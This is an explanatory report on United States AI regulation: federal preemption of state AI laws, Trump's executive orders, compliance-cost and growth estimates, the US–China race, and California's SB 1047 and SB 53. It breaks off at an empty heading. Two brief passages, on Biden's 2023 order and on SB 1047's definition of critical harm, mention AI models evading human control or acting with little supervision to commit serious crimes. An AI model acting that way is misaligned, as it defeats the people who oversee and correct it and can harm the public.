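# Federal deregulation, state AI laws and the argument that oversight slows growth in the United States

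## Who can regulate AI in the United States

Both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. States may legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents without federal permission. Congress may regulate commerce that crosses state lines, and a valid federal law takes precedence over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress has made little use of that power over AI, passing neither a national standard for AI companies nor a ban on state rules. Meanwhile, 38 states adopted AI laws in 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

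Most state AI laws are narrow. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a tally of 107 laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado put extensive duties on the companies that develop AI systems. The political fight is mostly about Colorado's law and a few later ones aimed at the developers of the most capable models.

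The White House and its allies want Congress to replace state AI laws they consider burdensome with one light national standard, because they expect a "patchwork" of state laws to slow growth and help China. Their opponents want Congress to learn from state laws rather than suspend them. Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* attributes this position to House Democratic leaders.

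### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". In preemption cases, courts ask what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the forms of preemption that the Supreme Court recognizes.

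Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. One example is the Great American AI Act, a 2026 bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), it would preempt state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years. It would spare state laws of general applicability and state laws on how people deploy and use AI products. A provision that lists such exceptions is called a savings clause.

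Even when a federal statute expressly preempts state law, courts must decide how far the preemption reaches. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post and expressly preempts inconsistent state law. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* describes a split among federal appeals courts over how the statute applies to recommendation algorithms. One court let a state-law claim proceed against TikTok over a dangerous video that its algorithm had recommended. Others have treated such algorithms as neutral tools with full immunity. The same state law could therefore be enforceable in some parts of the country and preempted in others.

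Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. It occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is one such field, so federal law would probably preempt a state's own radiation-safety rules for AI software that controls a reactor. AI as a whole is not such a field, because no federal scheme governs its development or use in private markets.

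Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement that relies on this idea. The FTC presumes that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a developer that alters those answers because of a state law against discriminatory effects may be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. The statement does not itself preempt any state law, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out, and courts may not accept the theory. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible for a company to comply with federal law as well.

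Under the presumption against preemption, judges sometimes assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and a 2016 decision suggested that it may not apply to express preemption clauses. It is also unclear how the presumption applies to laws about the most powerful AI models. Rubenstein observes that protecting residents from harm is a core state function, but that a state that regulates those models also affects national interests. Vague drafting in a federal AI bill would leave much of the outcome to the courts.

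### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The effect of a federal law on the states depends heavily on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that replaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place. Under ceiling preemption, no state may require more than the federal rule does. A company that wants a single rulebook gains little from a floor, because states can still set stricter rules. A ceiling limits a state with strict laws to whatever protection the federal rule provides.

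The federal standards Congress has used to limit state law have varied widely in strength. When food companies asked for relief from differing state labeling bills around 1990, Congress wrote tough nutrition-label rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. In 2014 Vermont enacted a labeling requirement for genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred such state rules and put a far weaker federal standard in their place. Congress compromised on car emissions in 1967, overriding state limits but allowing California, which had regulated first, to seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on these cases to argue that Congress usually sets a federal standard when it overrides state law, and tends to act once conflicting state laws have begun to multiply.

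A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and it need not come with any federal standard. The version that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have lasted ten years from enactment, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains.

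Such a ban may be unconstitutional if it stands alone. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from legalizing sports betting. The law gave orders to state legislatures, which the Tenth Amendment forbids, and placed no duty on private gamblers or betting companies and gave them no right. Rubenstein considers the House moratorium "almost certainly" a violation of the same kind. In the same decision, the Court approved of the Airline Deregulation Act, which kept states from regulating fares and routes, because it read the act as giving airlines a right to set their own. Congress could try to give AI developers a similar right, but it would have to be more than a by-product of the ban on states.

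Congress can also pay states not to regulate AI. In June 2025, Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to Senator Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. States may refuse the money, but the Supreme Court still requires such conditions to be clear, related to the program's purpose, and not coercive.

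### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It is not a statute, and Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the president generally cannot use one to void a state law. This applies to *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. A president can still tell federal officials to use their existing powers, and they have three main ones to use against state AI laws.

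The first is to sue. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that an order adds nothing to the Justice Department's legal powers, so government lawyers still have to show that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. One theory is that strict state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on the sale of pork and stressed that the Constitution mainly forbids states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders. Bullock expects the state laws on frontier AI safety to survive such a challenge. Rubenstein is less sure how courts would weigh the burdens, since a majority of the justices preserved the older balancing test. But a lawsuit can have effects well before any final judgment. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*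 that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI Act on the same day the Justice Department joined a company's suit against it.

Federal grants are another source of pressure. Washington distributes about a trillion dollars a year to state and local governments, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. But an agency can add only conditions that Congress has allowed. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation, which had tried to make its grants depend on cooperation with immigration enforcement. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant laws, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. States could bring similar claims over AI conditions. Winning might take years, though, and Bullock suggests that the risk of delayed money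 could discourage some legislatures from regulating AI, particularly in smaller conservative states.

Finally, the president can direct agencies to write rules. A binding federal regulation can preempt state law much as a statute can, but only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, regulates telecommunications services, but nearly all the specialists Bullock consulted on this point doubt that its authority extends to AI. Guidance documents are easier to issue, but they cannot preempt state law because they are not "Laws" under the Supremacy Clause.

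### How a federal AI bill becomes law

A more durable policy has to come from Congress. An ordinary bill needs a majority in both chambers, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 elections, so a preemption bill needs at least seven senators from outside the party, even if every Republican supports it.

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that limits Senate debate, so a bill can pass by simple majority without clearing the 60-vote hurdle. The Byrd rule restricts what such a bill may contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A bare ban on state AI laws would be hard to defend under this rule,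 which helps explain why senators tied the 2025 moratorium to broadband money.

Supporters of preemption could also attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Few members want to vote against it, but it still needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its managers tend to drop provisions that could keep it from passing. Supporters tried reconciliation and then the defense bill in 2025, and both attempts failed, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports.

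The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters of preemption need 60 votes in the Senate, while supporters of a strict federal law need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If neither side succeeds, the states keep their authority. Governors can also veto state bills, and several have vetoed or threatened to veto AI legislation.

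### From Biden's reporting rules to the AI Action Plan

Much of the legislation in dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, legislators usually rely on a compute threshold, which applies the law to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A company can estimate that number before training begins, but it is only a rough proxy for danger because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same computation. Many of these laws also require developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The leading developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, which is one reason Bullock regards California's 2025 law requiring them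 as light regulation.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the compute threshold into federal policy (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defense, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

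Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers search for dangerous behavior. The order also required owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report the clusters' location and capacity. At that speed, a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

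President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. Executive Order 14179 dealt with federal rules and did not address state AI laws.

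The White House turned to state laws in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. It argued, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". In the same sentence, it promised to leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that did not hold innovation back too much. Under the plan, the president's budget office was to ensure that agencies with AI-related funding programs considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limited funding where state rules might make it less effective. The FCC was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its own duties.

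The plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it called for more testing, partly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Trump went further than the plan on state regulation. At the summit where he presented it, he called for a "single federal standard" in place of rules from fifty states, Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* reports. The plan did not define "burdensome" or specify which funds were at stake, as CFO Dive noted at the time. This gave agencies wide discretion and left state legislators to guess which bills might cost them money.

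## Would AI rules slow growth or help China?

The complaint against "burdensome" state AI laws is mainly economic. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes the usual argument that large companies can afford lawyers for every state and start-ups cannot, while Chinese developers work under one national set of rules. The complaint combines several claims that need different evidence. The cost of complying with one law is different from the extra cost of complying with many. Opponents of state rules also expect companies and investors to leave strict states, and they warn that a fall in AI spending could hurt the whole economy or let China take the lead.

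### Compliance costs for small firms

Part of the cost of complying with a law is the same whatever the size of the company. Someone has to read the law, decide whether it applies, write the required documents and keep them up to date. A large company spreads that cost over far more revenue. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia relied on this argument in 2025, when he vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's AI Act because it "puts an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, quotes him in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*. These fixed costs also underlie the charge of regulatory capture, which is that large companies welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

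Some of the most detailed official cost estimates come from economists whom California commissioned to study new privacy rules on risk assessments and on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews their figures. The economists expected risk assessments to take a business 120 hours, or $6,768, in the first year. Adapting its automated decision systems would take 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000. Later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first. A business subject to both rules would therefore spend up to 0.8 percent of its revenue in the first year if that revenue were $5 million, and less than 0.01 percent if it were $500 million.

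Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the official figures are too low because many small firms would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the risk assessments alone would cost $17,760.

Rules for frontier developers seem to cost little relative to the size of the companies they cover. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed regulations to carry out the reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 order would take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups told the department that the real burden would be much greater. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first-year hours, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140.

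AEI used a similar method to estimate the work of complying with New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, as the legislature first passed it. The chatbots' estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which AEI equated to one full-time employee. California's economists assumed that lawyers cost about $101 an hour. At that rate, the highest estimate comes to roughly $283,000, or 0.06 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence because nobody has checked them against what companies spend, but a cost ten times higher would be less than 1 percent of that developer's revenue.

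Broad laws can cost much more. Rinehart (2025) also used chatbots to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that make consequential decisions, and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

A European figure also appears in the American debate. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study for the claim that compliance makes up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Mueller had earlier warned, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small or mid-sized firm using a "high-risk" AI system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose cost study was the basis for that number, objected. It had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it, and a company that already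 had such a system would not bear the full cost. None of these figures measures the cost of complying with an American state law.

A size threshold can spare small firms most of the burden. According to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), California's frontier safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its "large frontier developer" category begins at $500 million in annual revenue. Few start-ups train models of that size. Many other state measures have no threshold. Cicero Institute's *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It* points to an Illinois law that requires any employer, even one with a single employee, to give notice when it uses AI in an employment decision. It also criticizes a Washington State bill that would put the same duties on a five-person shop as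 on Microsoft.

Rules for large developers might still affect start-ups indirectly. Policy experts at Engine told S&P Global that the RAISE Act's audit and transparency requirements would make it harder for start-ups to build AI products. If compliance costs are as low as AEI estimates, they would hardly affect the price of using a model. But a developer might decide not to release a model it considered legally risky, and start-ups that depended on that model would lose access to it. The argument that regulation hurts small firms is therefore well founded for broad rules on how businesses use AI, but much weaker for frontier safety laws.

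### How much a patchwork adds

Suppose that complying with one AI law costs a company F, that N states have such laws, and that a share s of the work for the first law also counts toward each of the others. The company pays F once and then (1 − s) × F for each of the remaining N − 1 laws. Its total cost is:

F × [1 + (N − 1)(1 − s)]

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If F is $2 million, N is 4 and s is 0.8, the first law costs a developer $2 million and the other three cost $400,000 each, for a total of $3.2 million. That is 0.64 percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and 64 percent for a start-up with revenue of $5 million, unless a size threshold exempts the start-up.

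Most of that cost comes from the first law. If Congress preempted all four laws with a single, equally strict standard, each company would save $1.2 million in duplicated work, but the start-up's cost would still be 40 percent of its revenue. Removing the remaining cost would require a weaker standard or a size threshold.

The result also depends heavily on how much the laws overlap, as the table shows for the same $2 million law.

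| Share of work that carries over | Total cost with 4 state laws | Total cost with 50 state laws |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $100 million |
| 80 percent | $3.2 million | $21.6 million |
| 95 percent | $2.3 million | $6.9 million |

State frontier safety laws appear to overlap heavily. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* nonetheless describes the result as another unique state standard. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, but they can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one. California officials may also designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's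 own, or that address catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intent to follow those rules, and then does so, counts as complying with California's reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

State laws on chatbots differ far more. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and people can sue for $150,000 in damages. In the same session, the state passed another act that only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation. The patchwork argument is much stronger for chatbot laws, because the disclosures a company has written for other states do little to help it comply with a criminal ban on certain kinds of training.

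One prominent estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws concerns privacy, not AI. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Congress to preempt those laws. ITIF scored each state by the number of privacy restrictions it passed between 2003 and 2021. It assumed that restrictions matter more to industries that spend heavily on software per worker, and that laws in large markets such as California also affect businesses elsewhere. It then compared the scores with industry profits and found that a one-point increase in the resulting index was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits.

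ITIF applied this relationship to a scenario in which all 50 states pass privacy laws over 15 years, most of them mild and some strict. It estimated that laws in states other than their own would then cost American businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Small businesses, which ITIF defined as having fewer than 50 workers, would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of that.

These projections are based on a correlation. ITIF controlled for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but other lasting differences between states could also explain lower profits. It appears to have counted each state's restrictions in full even where they duplicate another state's, so the model cannot measure how much companies save when laws overlap. In the last year of the projection, businesses' home-state laws account for $127 billion of the $239 billion total. A federal privacy law would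 also impose costs of this kind.

Crenshaw and Richards (2025) presented a projection from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber adapted a study of Colorado's original AI Act to model the effect of applying the act's requirements nationwide. If the requirements slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17 percent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If they lowered productivity by 1 percent, it could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030. That GDP loss is about 0.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

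The 1 percent fall in productivity was a projection from the Colorado study, not an observed effect. The Chamber also modeled one set of requirements for the whole country rather than a patchwork of different state laws, so its result would be much the same if Congress had written Colorado's rules into federal law. The result is an argument against strict rules on AI use at any level of government.

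The Chamber also surveyed small businesses, and 65 percent worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale back their use of AI under rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. Owners' answers about a hypothetical law are a poor guide to what they will do, particularly since many may never have read the laws. A representative of The App Association, which opposes the patchwork of state laws, told S&P Global that the "full economic impact remains uncertain".

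### Would companies and investors leave?

The American Innovators Network's industry campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, warned that the RAISE Act would drive businesses out of the state. But moving would achieve little, because the act affects developers that do business in New York wherever their offices are. Crenshaw and Richards similarly complain that national companies must in effect follow the strictest state's laws no matter where they are headquartered.

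A company can avoid a state's law by withholding its product there, and some have. Illinois passed a biometric privacy law in 2008 that lets people sue over the use of face scans and similar data. According to ITIF, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI pulled out of Illinois, Nest left facial recognition out of its home devices there, and Google never fully released its Arts and Culture app in the state. The financial risk was large, with Facebook paying $650 million to settle a single case. By comparison, the amended RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

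The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018, is an older analogy for how AI rules might affect investment. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the law took effect, EU technology firms completed fewer venture funding rounds and raised less money relative to American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR. They also found that the number of new apps fell by half.

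These studies measured what happened after a law took effect, so they are better evidence than a projection. They support the claim that broad rules can discourage new firms. But the GDPR, unlike a frontier safety law, applies to companies of almost every size. It was also meant to harmonize the laws of the EU's member states, as ITIF itself notes. The losses economists found therefore followed the adoption of a common standard, so they are hard to use as evidence that a common standard solves the problem.

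No comparable study exists for American AI laws. The broad figures don't show investors leaving the country. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, Caixin Global (2026) reports. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) used records of earnings calls and found that, among publicly traded companies, all of the growth in capital and research spending came from the largest firms that spoke positively about AI. Those firms are also the best able to pay for compliance. Investment might have grown faster without state laws, and the main frontier AI laws are too new to judge. A proper test would compare firms exposed to a law with similar firms that were not, before and after it took effect.

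### AI spending and economic growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the government's upward revision partly to AI infrastructure construction and software investment. If the economy depends on AI spending, rules that deter even a little investment could seem dangerous.

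Economists disagree about how much of the growth comes from AI, mostly because they count different things. The national accounts have no category for AI, and American companies import much of their computing equipment. Because GDP measures domestic production, an imported server is added as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying one adds nothing directly to GDP.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimated how much AI-related spending contributed to US growth. They added up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. They present the result as a rough approximation, since it includes software and power projects unrelated to AI. By this measure, AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth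 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios (2026). In the last quarter of 2025 it contributed only 0.14 points, because imports offset most of its gross contribution of 0.75 points.

Estimates of AI's share of growth depend almost as much on which spending is counted as on whether imports are subtracted. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, attributes 50 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to all information-processing equipment, software and data center construction. The share falls to 44 percent under a narrower definition of technology spending, and to 36 percent after net imports are subtracted. Knightley settles on about a third. The analysis also cites a much-cited estimate by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, that technology and software investment contributed 92 percent of growth in the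 first half of 2025.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. The consultancy Pantheon attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). AI spending clearly contributes to growth, but few of the estimates show that it accounts for "most of the growth" once imports are subtracted.

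These shares don't measure what would happen if the spending stopped, because interest rates and other investment would adjust. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one without a data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of it went to imports, and higher interest rates held back other sectors such as housing. The effect was about 0.6 percent after including the rise in AI-related stocks, which encourages households to spend.

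If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, the same model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but stresses that it comes from just one model. Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports that without AI investment and stock gains, growth over the past year would have been between half a point and just over one point weaker, and the country would probably not have been in recession. Gangnes warns, however, that a sharp fall in AI stocks could push the economy into one. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the consultancy Capital Economics also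 expects a retreat in AI investment to slow growth without causing a recession, if demand for AI services holds up.

A state law would probably have a much smaller effect than the end of the boom. As an illustration, if a law deterred a tenth of the extra data center spending and the effects in Furman's model scale in proportion, GDP would be about 0.03 percent lower, or 0.06 percent lower if AI stocks also lost a tenth of their gains. The argument that oversight slows growth depends on how much investment a safety law would deter, which none of these economists estimated.

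A better version of the growth argument concerns productivity. Furman's simulation leaves out any increase in what workers can produce with AI. That effect seems small so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, likewise told Axios that AI is only part of the explanation. In his analysis, most of the improvement comes from heavier use of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms.

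The productivity gains from AI could become much larger as businesses reorganize around it. Rules that delayed this would cost the economy more than any current estimate, because lost productivity growth compounds each year. This is a serious reason to be careful with rules on how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, but it matters less for reporting duties that apply to a handful of developers.

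### Would China gain?

A state AI law would help China only if it slowed American developers enough to matter and Chinese developers had the means to take advantage. How much delay matters depends on the size of the American lead.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of model capability, finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But Stanford's AI Index reports that the gap "has effectively closed" and that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). In March 2026 the top American model was ahead by 2.7 percent. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, but the two sources disagree about whether China has ever led.

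More recent evidence suggests a US lead of several months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) also put the Chinese lag at just a few months. That month the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) recounts that, on 35 tests Moonshot published, the model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers tend to choose tests that suit their models, so these results probably overstate how well Kimi K3 compares.

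A rule that held back every new American model for three months would use up almost half of a seven-month lead over China. But publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident need not delay a release. If complying with the RAISE Act takes about one employee's time at each developer, as AEI estimated, it is unlikely to eliminate the American lead. The argument that rules would help China is much more plausible against mandatory waiting periods or a licensing system than against the transparency laws that states have passed.

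Access to chips limits Chinese developers more directly. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. A Chinese company that cannot get enough of them will gain less from an American delay. The federal government sets export controls, and state safety laws do not loosen them.

Chinese developers also face regulation at home. Under national measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the government's content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Even the Fortune opinion piece concedes that Beijing does not regulate lightly. It objects that Chinese rules, unlike American ones, are the same across the country.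 China's progress under these rules suggests that regulation alone does not decide the race. It lends some support to a single national standard in the United States, but not to a weak one.

### Accidents, trust and the value of delay

An estimate of compliance costs doesn't include the harm the rules prevent. In the simplest comparison, a law is worth having if its yearly cost is less than the cost of an accident multiplied by the amount the law lowers the yearly chance of that accident. Suppose ten developers each spend the $283,000 that follows from AEI's highest estimate for the RAISE Act, for a total of about $2.8 million. To justify that cost, the law would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by about 0.28 percentage points, or roughly one in 350. For a more costly accident, a smaller reduction would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured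 how much a published safety framework reduces the chance of an accident. The reduction could be zero if developers would have taken the same precautions anyway.

Supporters of regulation also expect it to help the industry by building trust. A hospital may hesitate to buy an AI system whose risks it cannot judge, and a common set of safety rules could reassure it. Adoption has room to grow, since Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. But distrust is only one possible reason. Soto and colleagues point out that fitting AI into a company's existing systems is often costly. In the Chamber's survey, by contrast, small businesses said that regulation would make them use AI less. Neither side has evidence from before and after a state law took effect.

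People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe dispute the economic argument's premise that delay is harmful. They see delay as a benefit because it gives developers more time to find dangerous behavior and governments more time to prepare. Someone who believes there is even a small chance of a disaster that kills millions may accept a considerable loss of growth to reduce it. Opponents can reply that the chance is too low, that a few more months would not make the models safer, or that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up. The disagreement is largely about those judgments, and estimates of GDP cannot settle it. Both sides also assume that the rules would significantly slow development. A law that mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents probably does little to slow them down, so it would do little harm to growth and provide little extra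 time to prepare.

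## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. It lets developers decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but the largest must publish their methods and follow them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills.

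### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

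The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime for a person. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

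Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

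From 2026, SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

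The bill would have let the attorney general sue for violations and seek penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Liability would have depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a developer would not have been automatically liable for whatever its model did. Courts would have considered, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

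### The economic case against the bill

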